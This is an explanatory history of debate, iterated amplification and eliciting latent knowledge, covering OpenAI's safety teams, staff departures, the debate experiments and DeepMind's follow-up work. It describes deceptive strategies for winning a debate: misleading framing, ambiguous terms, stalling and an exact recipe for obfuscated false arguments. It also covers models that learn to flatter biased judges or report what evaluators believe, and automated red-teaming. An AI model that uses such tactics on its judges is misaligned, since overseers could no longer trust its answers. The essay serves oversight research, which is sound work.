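# Why debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge developed outside Anthropic

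## OpenAI's safety teams and who left between 2019 and 2021

Debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge are three lines of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person trains a model with help from copies of it, which answer subquestions, and the process then repeats with the improved model. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, when training might instead teach it to report what a human evaluator would believe. All three are meant to address the problem that AI systems may do work people cannot check.

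Debate and iterated amplification began at OpenAI. At the end of 2020, a group of OpenAI staff, several of whom had led safety work, left to found Anthropic. But debate continued mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and amplification continued inside OpenAI. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) got its name at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit.

Debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) developed outside Anthropic because the people who worked on them stayed where they were or moved to other organizations. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate proposal, had already left OpenAI when Anthropic's founders split from it. Paul Christiano, the main advocate of amplification, left a month after OpenAI announced the split, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Most of his team was still at OpenAI in 2022. Anthropic's founders came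 largely from other parts of OpenAI: interpretability, research on how models improve with size, engineering for the language model GPT-3, and policy. However, nobody used the name ELK until after the split, and Anthropic itself later worked on debate.

### Learning from human feedback

All three lines of research build on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave its modern form. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets a system act by trial and error and rewards it according to a score, which is fine for a video game and no use for a task whose score nobody can write down. RLHF learns the score from people. A person sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, assigns each output a number r and turns the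 difference into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The system then trains on the reward model's scores instead of human judgments, while people continue to compare some of its new outputs to keep the reward model up to date.

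The main problem this first version solved was the amount of human time required. Using a person directly as the source of reward would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues instead had contractors watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose between them in three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried, and about an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and Dario Amodei were then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Amodei and the sixth author, Tom Brown, later helped to found Anthropic, so the split did not leave either side without RLHF.

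### When people cannot judge the answer

RLHF requires people to recognise a good output but not to produce one, which Christiano and colleagues counted as an advantage. A contractor who could never steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still see which of two attempts came closer. This advantage disappears on tasks where good outputs are also hard to recognise. Someone who has not read a long book cannot easily tell an accurate summary from a fluent one with a false claim in the middle. A reward model trained on that person's choices learns their mistakes along with their sound judgements, and reinforcement learning then pushes the system towards whatever scores well, even though a convincing error can score higher than a true statement.

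OpenAI encountered a mild form of this problem in its first attempts to train language models this way, when the models produced summaries that the paid labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the next project, in which the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. Labellers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This worked because the researchers could read a Reddit post and decide for themselves which summary of it was better. On a task that the researchers can't judge either, they have no reliable judgments to train the labellers to match.

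Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot judge well unaided. The phrase goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems*, Google Brain researchers led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, was therefore thinking about the problem before OpenAI had any of the teams described below.

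On 24 April 2019, Irving presented OpenAI's safety research in slides titled *Safety at OpenAI*. He warned that direct feedback might break for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. To illustrate this, he plotted the reward a human would predict and the actual reward against the strength of the AI system, with the human level marked on the horizontal axis. He hoped the two rewards would stay close together beyond that level, and his proposed method was that "AIs help supervise AIs". He named three closely related ways to do this: amplification, debate, and DeepMind's recursive reward modelling, which uses models trained on human feedback to help people evaluate the next, harder task.

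### The four safety subteams

In the same slides Irving divided OpenAI's work into capability, policy and safety, and safety into four subteams.

Reflection learned what people want by asking them questions, and aimed for the answers they would endorse "after reflection". It included human feedback, amplification and debate. Irving relied on questions because nobody had satisfactory formal definitions of properties such as honesty or morality, so a system would have to learn them from human answers.

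Clarity worked on interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes internally. Irving wrote that the team would only observe at first, but might later train harmful thoughts away or remove them by a kind of surgery. Robustness assumed that the training objective was right and studied what could still go wrong, such as accidents during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs. Foresight studied how neural networks scale, partly to learn whether and when AGI might arrive.

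A year later Danny Hernandez, a member of Foresight, described the safety teams in an interview (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*). By then Christiano led Reflection. Foresight consisted mostly of former physicists and had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that language models improve smoothly and predictably as they grow. An earlier Foresight paper, *How AI Training Scales*, introduced a measurement that predicts how many computers can usefully train a given system at once. Clarity had just released Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every layer of several well-known networks. Hernandez also mentioned a team working on safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage. His example was a cleaning robot that should never break a vase, even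 once to learn that vases break.

Safe exploration was one of Irving's three topics for Robustness. In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of training environments for it, alongside a paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Neither the release nor the paper names a head of the Robustness team. Leadership is easier to establish for Clarity, since Chris Olah ran OpenAI's interpretability work from 2018 until 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Irving led the Reflection team before he moved to DeepMind, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*.

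| Subteam | Work | Known leaders | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Learning from human feedback, amplification, debate | Geoffrey Irving (dates not established); Paul Christiano (by May 2020) | Irving to DeepMind; Christiano to ARC |
| Clarity | Interpretability | Chris Olah | Anthropic |
| Foresight | Scaling of neural networks, measurement of AI progress | Not established; Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan were lead authors of its scaling papers | McCandlish and Kaplan to Anthropic |
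| Robustness | Safe exploration, uncertainty, adversarial inputs | Not established | Not established for a leader; Dario Amodei, a co-author of its safe-exploration work, to Anthropic |

Despite gaps in the information, it is fairly clear that the leading people in interpretability and scaling went to Anthropic, while the two known leaders of Reflection went elsewhere.

### Reflection in its last year before the split

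The summarisation paper is the best evidence of who belonged to Reflection in 2020. Asterisks mark seven of its nine authors as members: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano, the team's leader. The other two, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei, have no asterisk.

The seven extended RLHF from games to language. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter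 model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

One detail of the method bears on the oversight problem. The model did not train on the reward r alone, but on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where x is the post and y the summary. The fraction compares how probable the summary is under the model in training, π_RL, with how probable it was under the imitation-trained model that it started from, π_SFT. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that drifts towards summaries its predecessor would hardly ever have written pays for the drift. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the outputs close to the kind that the reward model had seen in training, because only there did its scores rest on human judgements. The penalty keeps a model near familiar ground. It does nothing to help people judge harder material.

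That was where Reflection meant to go next. In the autumn of 2020 Christiano advertised for engineers and researchers in a post called *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, and set out how his team of seven divided its effort:

- 20% went to applying basic alignment methods to the API, the commercial service through which customers used GPT-3.
- 60% went to tasks too hard for humans to evaluate. The team was training models to summarise more text than its human trainers had time to read, with weaker systems reading short passages and helping to oversee stronger ones that read long stretches.
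- 20% went to conceptual research on domains that no one yet knew how to oversee, and to experiments with debates between humans.

Christiano hoped that successful ideas would move up the list from concept to prototype to product. The largest share of the effort followed the logic of amplification, in which a person judges a big answer with the help of smaller answers from other models. Work on debate, which by then consisted of human experiments, took up part of the last fifth, which also included an early form of ELK. Christiano wrote that the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers could use the "knowledge" that a model acquires in training.

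Just before the split, one small team was working on all three strands, one of which did not yet have a name. The team was also tied to OpenAI's products. Christiano told applicants that GPT-3's misalignment affected the company's "bottom line", because customers preferred a service that tried to help them to one that predicted the next word of internet text. He expected to hire only one or two more people in the following months. The team was small enough that it could lose a research direction if a few people resigned.

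### Departures and arrivals

Irving left first, though public sources give only a range for the date. He was presenting OpenAI's safety work in April 2019. Christiano led Reflection by May 2020, and the summarisation paper's list of members that September does not include Irving. By July 2022 Irving led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, the role he held when he spoke to Filan (2022) in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and then co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He was working there when Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

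The larger departure came in December 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Commenters on the forum LessWrong collected names in a thread titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Olah and Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, had announced their departures on Twitter. Second-hand reports added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. According to LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. These are informal sources for the exact months, but the people they name did go on to Anthropic.

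One commenter in the thread wrote that the news made OpenAI look worse for AI risk, and that the biggest uncertainty was what would happen to Christiano and his team. Christiano left at the end of January 2021 but did not join Anthropic. He spent the next few months on planning and theoretical research before announcing ARC, where he was then the only researcher. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's own notice, he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

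OpenAI filled the gap by hiring from DeepMind. Leike, a co-author of the 2017 RLHF paper, joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modelling (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), and took over the alignment team. Between 2019 and early 2021, DeepMind gained debate's lead author, while OpenAI gained a leading researcher on DeepMind's approach to scalable oversight. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he now co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

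### How much of the safety staff left

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, disputed a belief common in the field that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. In a post called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he wrote that, apart from interpretability, the main group working on alignment at the time of the split was Reflection, which OpenAI had since renamed the Alignment team. He said that four of the seven Reflection members on the summarisation paper were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI were now doing alignment research, compared with 100 on capabilities and 15 on policy. The alignment staff had grown several times over since Christiano's advertisement.

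Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the count was literally true but misleading, because it covered only one team. As he understood it, though he said he might be totally wrong, many people at OpenAI who cared about safety had other jobs, often in engineering, and disagreed with the leadership about safety and other priorities. When Dario Amodei left, a substantial number of them left too. Some joined Anthropic, some joined the alignment organisation Redwood Research, and some, like Christiano, set up on their own.

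Howie Lempel, another commenter, also accepted the figure and asked what it would look like weighted by seniority. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team before his promotion and was an author of the summarisation paper. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams as a vice-president, and Olah had led interpretability. Lempel also listed Brown, McCandlish, Kaplan, Henighan, Clark, Hernandez, Askell, Joseph and Mann. He warned that he had worked largely from LinkedIn, had almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI and did not know why any of them had left. In response, Hilton added a line to his post saying that the count alone was not meant to give a complete picture of the split.

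Habryka and Lempel were measuring how much safety-minded talent OpenAI lost, and on that question their argument is stronger. Hilton's narrower figure is more informative about debate, amplification and the beginnings of ELK, because it covers the people who were working on them. However, it describes OpenAI as of August 2022, and Hilton was then an employee whose chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims are no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer holds many of its opinions. He also warned that the company and its leadership tend to make misleading statements, but he did not withdraw the count of the seven.

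Olah, who had led the interpretability team, did go to Anthropic. According to the same post, most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of his former group were still at the company in 2022, but most of them had moved to other work. The Reflection team lost its leader within weeks of Olah's departure, yet its research continued. Hilton pointed to its new work on summarising whole books and on models that criticise their own answers. Leike's arrival and the four members who stayed are likely reasons for the difference. Both fit Hilton's account that OpenAI's leaders controlled staff and resources but left particular research directions largely to the researchers.

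## How debate works and where OpenAI's experiments stopped

OpenAI's work on debate began with a theoretical proposal in 2018, moved on to debates between people in 2019 and 2020, and stopped at a problem the researchers could not solve. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the limits of human feedback on answers that people cannot check. A second AI system could help by pointing out a flaw in an answer, but people may not be able to tell whether the flaw is real. The first system should therefore get a chance to reply, and the second to answer that reply. This exchange, taken to its limit, is a debate. Amodei, as a co-author, already knew the idea when he helped to found Anthropic.

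### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two copies of one AI system, Alice and Bob, play as follows:

1. Both see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the one who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

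In his 2019 slides, Irving imagined debates of 20 to 100 sentences, with one point for the winner and minus one for the loser. The system learns by debating itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by self-play. As in RLHF, a reward model replaces the human judge in most debates. The debates supply the reward during training, so once training is over the system can state its answer without a debate.

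Alice's and Bob's rewards are deliberately opposed. If both could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could settle on consistent lies, and the judge would have no independent way of finding out. Both are also free to give the true answer, unlike a lawyer or a member of a debating club, who may have to defend a position that someone else chose.

Irving and colleagues hoped that both players would tell the truth, because they thought that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend the lie wherever the opponent attacks it, while the opponent has to expose only one false step. If this is right, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis that only experiments could settle and that might hold for some questions but not others.

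### Why one line of argument can be enough

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins.

A full analysis would cover every argument and every reply to it, forming a tree that soon grows too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path through this tree, so the debaters never discussed beaches, Hawaii, or the weather in Alaska in February. But Alice wanted to win, and if she had known of a better reply anywhere along the path, she would have used it. Her defeat is therefore evidence about the branches that nobody explored, provided that she played well.

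Irving and colleagues made the reasoning exact with the task of counting prime numbers. There are six primes between 1 and 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her for separate counts of the lower and upper halves of the range. Her counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one and asks her to split that half in the same way, and they repeat this until only one number is left.

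| Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and, at the end, notice that 15 is 3 times 5, without ever counting the primes. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. If Alice had said six, all her later counts could have been true as well, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

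Bob can only do his part if he knows which half contains the false count. He knows here because he can count primes too. Much of the later trouble with debate came from cases where the debater in Bob's position couldn't tell which part of the argument was wrong.

### What the comparison with complexity theory assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need, to describe which problems debate might solve. They replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

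Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent offers an answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues compared the first case to learning from human examples and the second to learning from human feedback. Debate adds an opponent. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice's side of question q is right if

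∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is something Alice can say such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with her. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "whatever" to the front of the formula and allows harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved it.

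The result holds for an ideal game in which the judge is slow but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect any real system to solve everything in PSPACE. The theory did give them hope that a limited judge need not limit the system in training. They also found that the halving trick for checking a long simulation works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible even though the final result is extremely unlikely.

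### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue about anything interesting, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters' fuller view stood in for a better understanding than the judge's.

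The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a harder version. They then assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. The players took turns revealing one pixel each. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones, such as those along the part of a 5 that looks like a 6. In the main version of the game, each player had to name a digit before revealing any pixels, and the judge chose between those two digits. In the other version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

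| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar not committed | With debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player beat the random-pixel baseline in every comparison. Making the liar commit accounted for most of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. Moving second also helped. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, explained the honest player's success with the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this might be an artifact of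 their rules, because an honest player allowed to reveal black pixels could have ruled out an 8 by showing one where an 8 would be white.

The players chose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game (10,000 per move in this case), rather than learning to debate through training. They had full access to the judge during the search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honesty wins this particular game when both sides play well. It did not test whether training would produce such play, or whether people would judge as reliably as a fixed network.

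The team also built a website where people could play all three roles. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it, and each could reveal one pixel. If Alice said that a small patch was the cat's green eye, Bob might say it was a blade of grass, and Alice would point out that grass would continue above and below the patch. In informal games the honest player usually won. But a person needs time to invent a consistent lie, so a judge could catch the liar just by asking questions quickly. An AI might not have that weakness, and OpenAI's players usually limited how fast the judge could ask.

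### Why Irving and Askell wanted experiments on people

The paper had already raised the worry that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Debaters trained to win will learn to say whatever persuades the judge, and a biased judge could reward a flattering falsehood every time. Irving and Askell (2019) made this the central question of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. It would improve the verdicts of a judge who drops a prejudice when someone points it out, but if the judge enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, both debaters would learn to confirm it.

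They suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people are on. In his slides two months later, Irving admitted that the threshold itself was mostly an educated guess, and wrote that humans feel close to it. He had tried to model the threshold mathematically but had not found a model that satisfied him.

Irving and Askell proposed having people play both debaters and the judge, and studying how the judges did. The question was about human judgement, so better machine learning would not answer it, and researchers did not have to wait for AI systems that could debate in ordinary language. The experimenters would need to know the right answer, the judge should not know it, and the wrong answer had to be plausible. The debaters had to know more than the judge, and the full argument had to be too long for one of them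 to write out. The judge also needed some facts to check, since debating the result of a coin toss is not useful if the judge will never see it.

A few informal trials showed Irving and Askell how easily the format could decide the result. In one, experts debated a question from theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who declared the liar the winner. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out and so couldn't correct the mistake. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether some people judge better than others, whether training helps, and whether someone who judges well in one field does so in another. They suggested looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who had outperformed many professionals in Philip Tetlock's research. In *AI safety needs social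 scientists*, a companion post on OpenAI's website, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs on the project.

### Debates about physics

A group within Reflection began these experiments in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving, so Irving was probably still at OpenAI for at least part of that time. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments.

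OpenAI's researchers took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the physics debated the answer, one of them honestly, before a judge who knew little physics. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

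The first debates were free exchanges of statements of up to 350 characters, with judges from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Many judges rushed. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these debates still did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues gave up on measuring small improvements with large samples. Instead, they ran debates, looked for a way the liar could win, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions and more devious debaters.

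The first problem was that the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject, and the judge lost track of what remained unanswered. So the team introduced rounds, in which both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to parts of the other's argument. Each subsequent round dealt with only one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

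The problem with framing was harder to notice. A dishonest debater who spoke first could break the question down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. The honest debater could only attack that account and had no chance to give a better one. The new rules had both debaters move at the same time, and each had to make their own case as well as attack the other's.

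These tighter rules exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one debate, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air inside it in one part of the argument, and the ice alone in another. Each part was defensible under its own meaning, but no single meaning supported both. The honest debater could not easily explain the switch in 250 characters to a judge who would see only one part closely.

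The solution was cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, another member of Reflection. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it says that "the iceberg" includes the air, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that needs ice alone, and vice versa. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the theoretical version of the game, this rule raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as asking a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the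 debate.

A liar could also stall by steering every round towards a pointless question, so the team made debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is regains those points by reaching it, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing them. When debaters gave probabilities, the team stopped training them to win as often as possible. If an event has a 98% chance of happening and the liar says 99.99%, the liar will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes removes this advantage.

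### Obfuscated arguments

One problem remained after all of these changes, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a long argument that contains a flaw neither debater can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so the argument must contain a mistake, but can't say where it is.

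Suppose the argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and the judge can check one step. In the ideal game, the honest debater points to the false step and wins every time. If neither debater knows which step is false, the honest debater has to guess, and the judge finds the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a correct step while the honest debater insists, without evidence, that another step must be wrong.

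Telling judges to distrust any long argument that an opponent complains about wouldn't help, because a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a sound argument. If a second argument also has 100 steps and all of them are true, the opponent can still say that it contains a flaw that is too hard to find. Suppose a judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. If the judge checks one random step and finds it correct, the chance of a flaw should fall only from 50% to 49.7%. Checking ten different steps of a flawed argument would find the flaw 10% of the time. Reaching 90% would take 90 checks, and a judge who has read that much of the argument hardly needs a debate.

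Arguments are dangerous when they are long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument if it was short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only when it contained many of them. For example, in a robust argument where a false conclusion required at least 30 false steps out of 100, ten random checks would find one of them about 98% of the time.

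Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one assertion is false. If A is true, it cannot imply something false, so the second assertion is wrong. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong and the second is correct, because by the usual convention of logic a false statement implies anything. The liar can defend each assertion with two more in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, only one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

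The physics debates used a looser form of this recipe. The liar chose sub-claims that sounded like what an honest expert would say and that had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. When they compared these arguments with honest ones for the right answers, they found that the honest ones could also be long, with more than 20 claims, any of which might invalidate the whole argument if it were false.

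Irving had anticipated this difficulty in his 2019 slides, where Alice claims that there are no black swans because otherwise Bob could have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is a strong searcher, and the judge may have no way to know whether he is. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people arguing about ordinary physics could often create such situations on purpose without making the argument look strange.

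The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters who can find any flaw, however large the argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA (Merlin–Arthur), where a debater can write out the whole argument and a judge with access to random numbers can check it. Debate might still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, but not with arguments far too long for the debaters. One commenter suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, which is hard to turn into reasons for a layperson.

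### Why the problem reached amplification too

Amplification also relies on breaking a large question into smaller ones, but a single system answers them, with no opponent. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues said they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and that both methods reach PSPACE in theory. Barnes explained in the comments on the post how amplification has the same weakness. A breakdown of a question may include subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can look just like a good one and still produce a wrong answer, and nobody can tell the two apart without checking the whole tree.

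This exposed a broader limit on both methods. Barnes and Christiano distinguished what a model works out step by step from what it learns by finding patterns in data. Debate suits the first kind of knowledge. But a model may have learned from millions of examples that a certain sign usually means rain, without a chain of reasons for it. To defend the rule in a debate, it would have to argue about how well the rule had worked on all those examples, most of which it no longer remembers. Christiano was already working on another approach to this kind of knowledge, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation. In the post, he and Barnes aimed to make models "honestly tell us everything they know", which is close to the problem that ARC later named ELK.

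### What OpenAI left untested

In an April 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes acknowledged that the evidence for obfuscated arguments was thin, and called "experiments" a slightly strong word for what she had done. Her team had constructed a number of these arguments and judged from them that a practised debater could probably produce more. They had not shown this robustly, and she did not think other people were obliged to believe it. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She still thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful" than they had hoped.

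It was also unclear whether the problem would be as bad outside physics, or whether AI systems would discover the strategy in training. The physics debates did not address the 2019 plan to test biased judges on moral questions. The debaters were all people, so the experiments could not test the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which two honest systems forget how to refute lies and one of them starts lying again. A researcher at Anthropic later took up the proposal in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*.

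By the time of the interview, Christiano had left OpenAI, and Barnes was still there but no longer working on debate. Irving continued that work at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power, beginning in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

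## Debate at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

At DeepMind, Irving's Scalable Alignment team first built parts that a debate system would need, rather than continuing directly from the physics experiments. He told Filan in 2022 that he was still building up to debate and had not yet implemented the full system, with long debates over many rounds. In 2023 he and two colleagues returned to the theory. He continued that work, often with DeepMind researchers, as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

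### The parts that came first

In a 2022 hiring notice, DeepMind summed up the team's approach as making AI critique itself, with debate as one method. Agents would explain themselves to human supervisors, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they were wrong. The researchers also wanted to ensure that these explanations matched the agents' real reasoning and were not justifications invented after a decision. They would also look for failures that ordinary use does not reveal.

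Ethan Perez, Irving and colleagues automated that last search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. One language model wrote questions, perhaps a million of them, a second model answered, and a classifier flagged the bad answers. Irving explained to Filan that the classifier could raise many false alarms, because people would check whatever it flagged, as long as it missed few real failures. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The opponent in a debate needs the same skill, because it has to find weak points that the judge would overlook.

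A debate also has to end in something the judge can check, and the facts every judge already knows often aren't enough. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), by Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, describes GopherCite, an attempt to give judges more facts they can check. The model looks up documents and backs each answer with a quotation that the judge can read. Human raters found its answers good and well supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of the questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. A quotation can still support a false claim, so someone also has to be able to challenge the evidence.

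Irving also wanted to let a model look things up because he had come to think that a good summary can depend on more than the article. OpenAI had chosen summarisation for its early experiments because a summary seemed to need only the article, which kept the task small. But a good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and many summaries in one dataset included currency conversions that their writers had looked up elsewhere.

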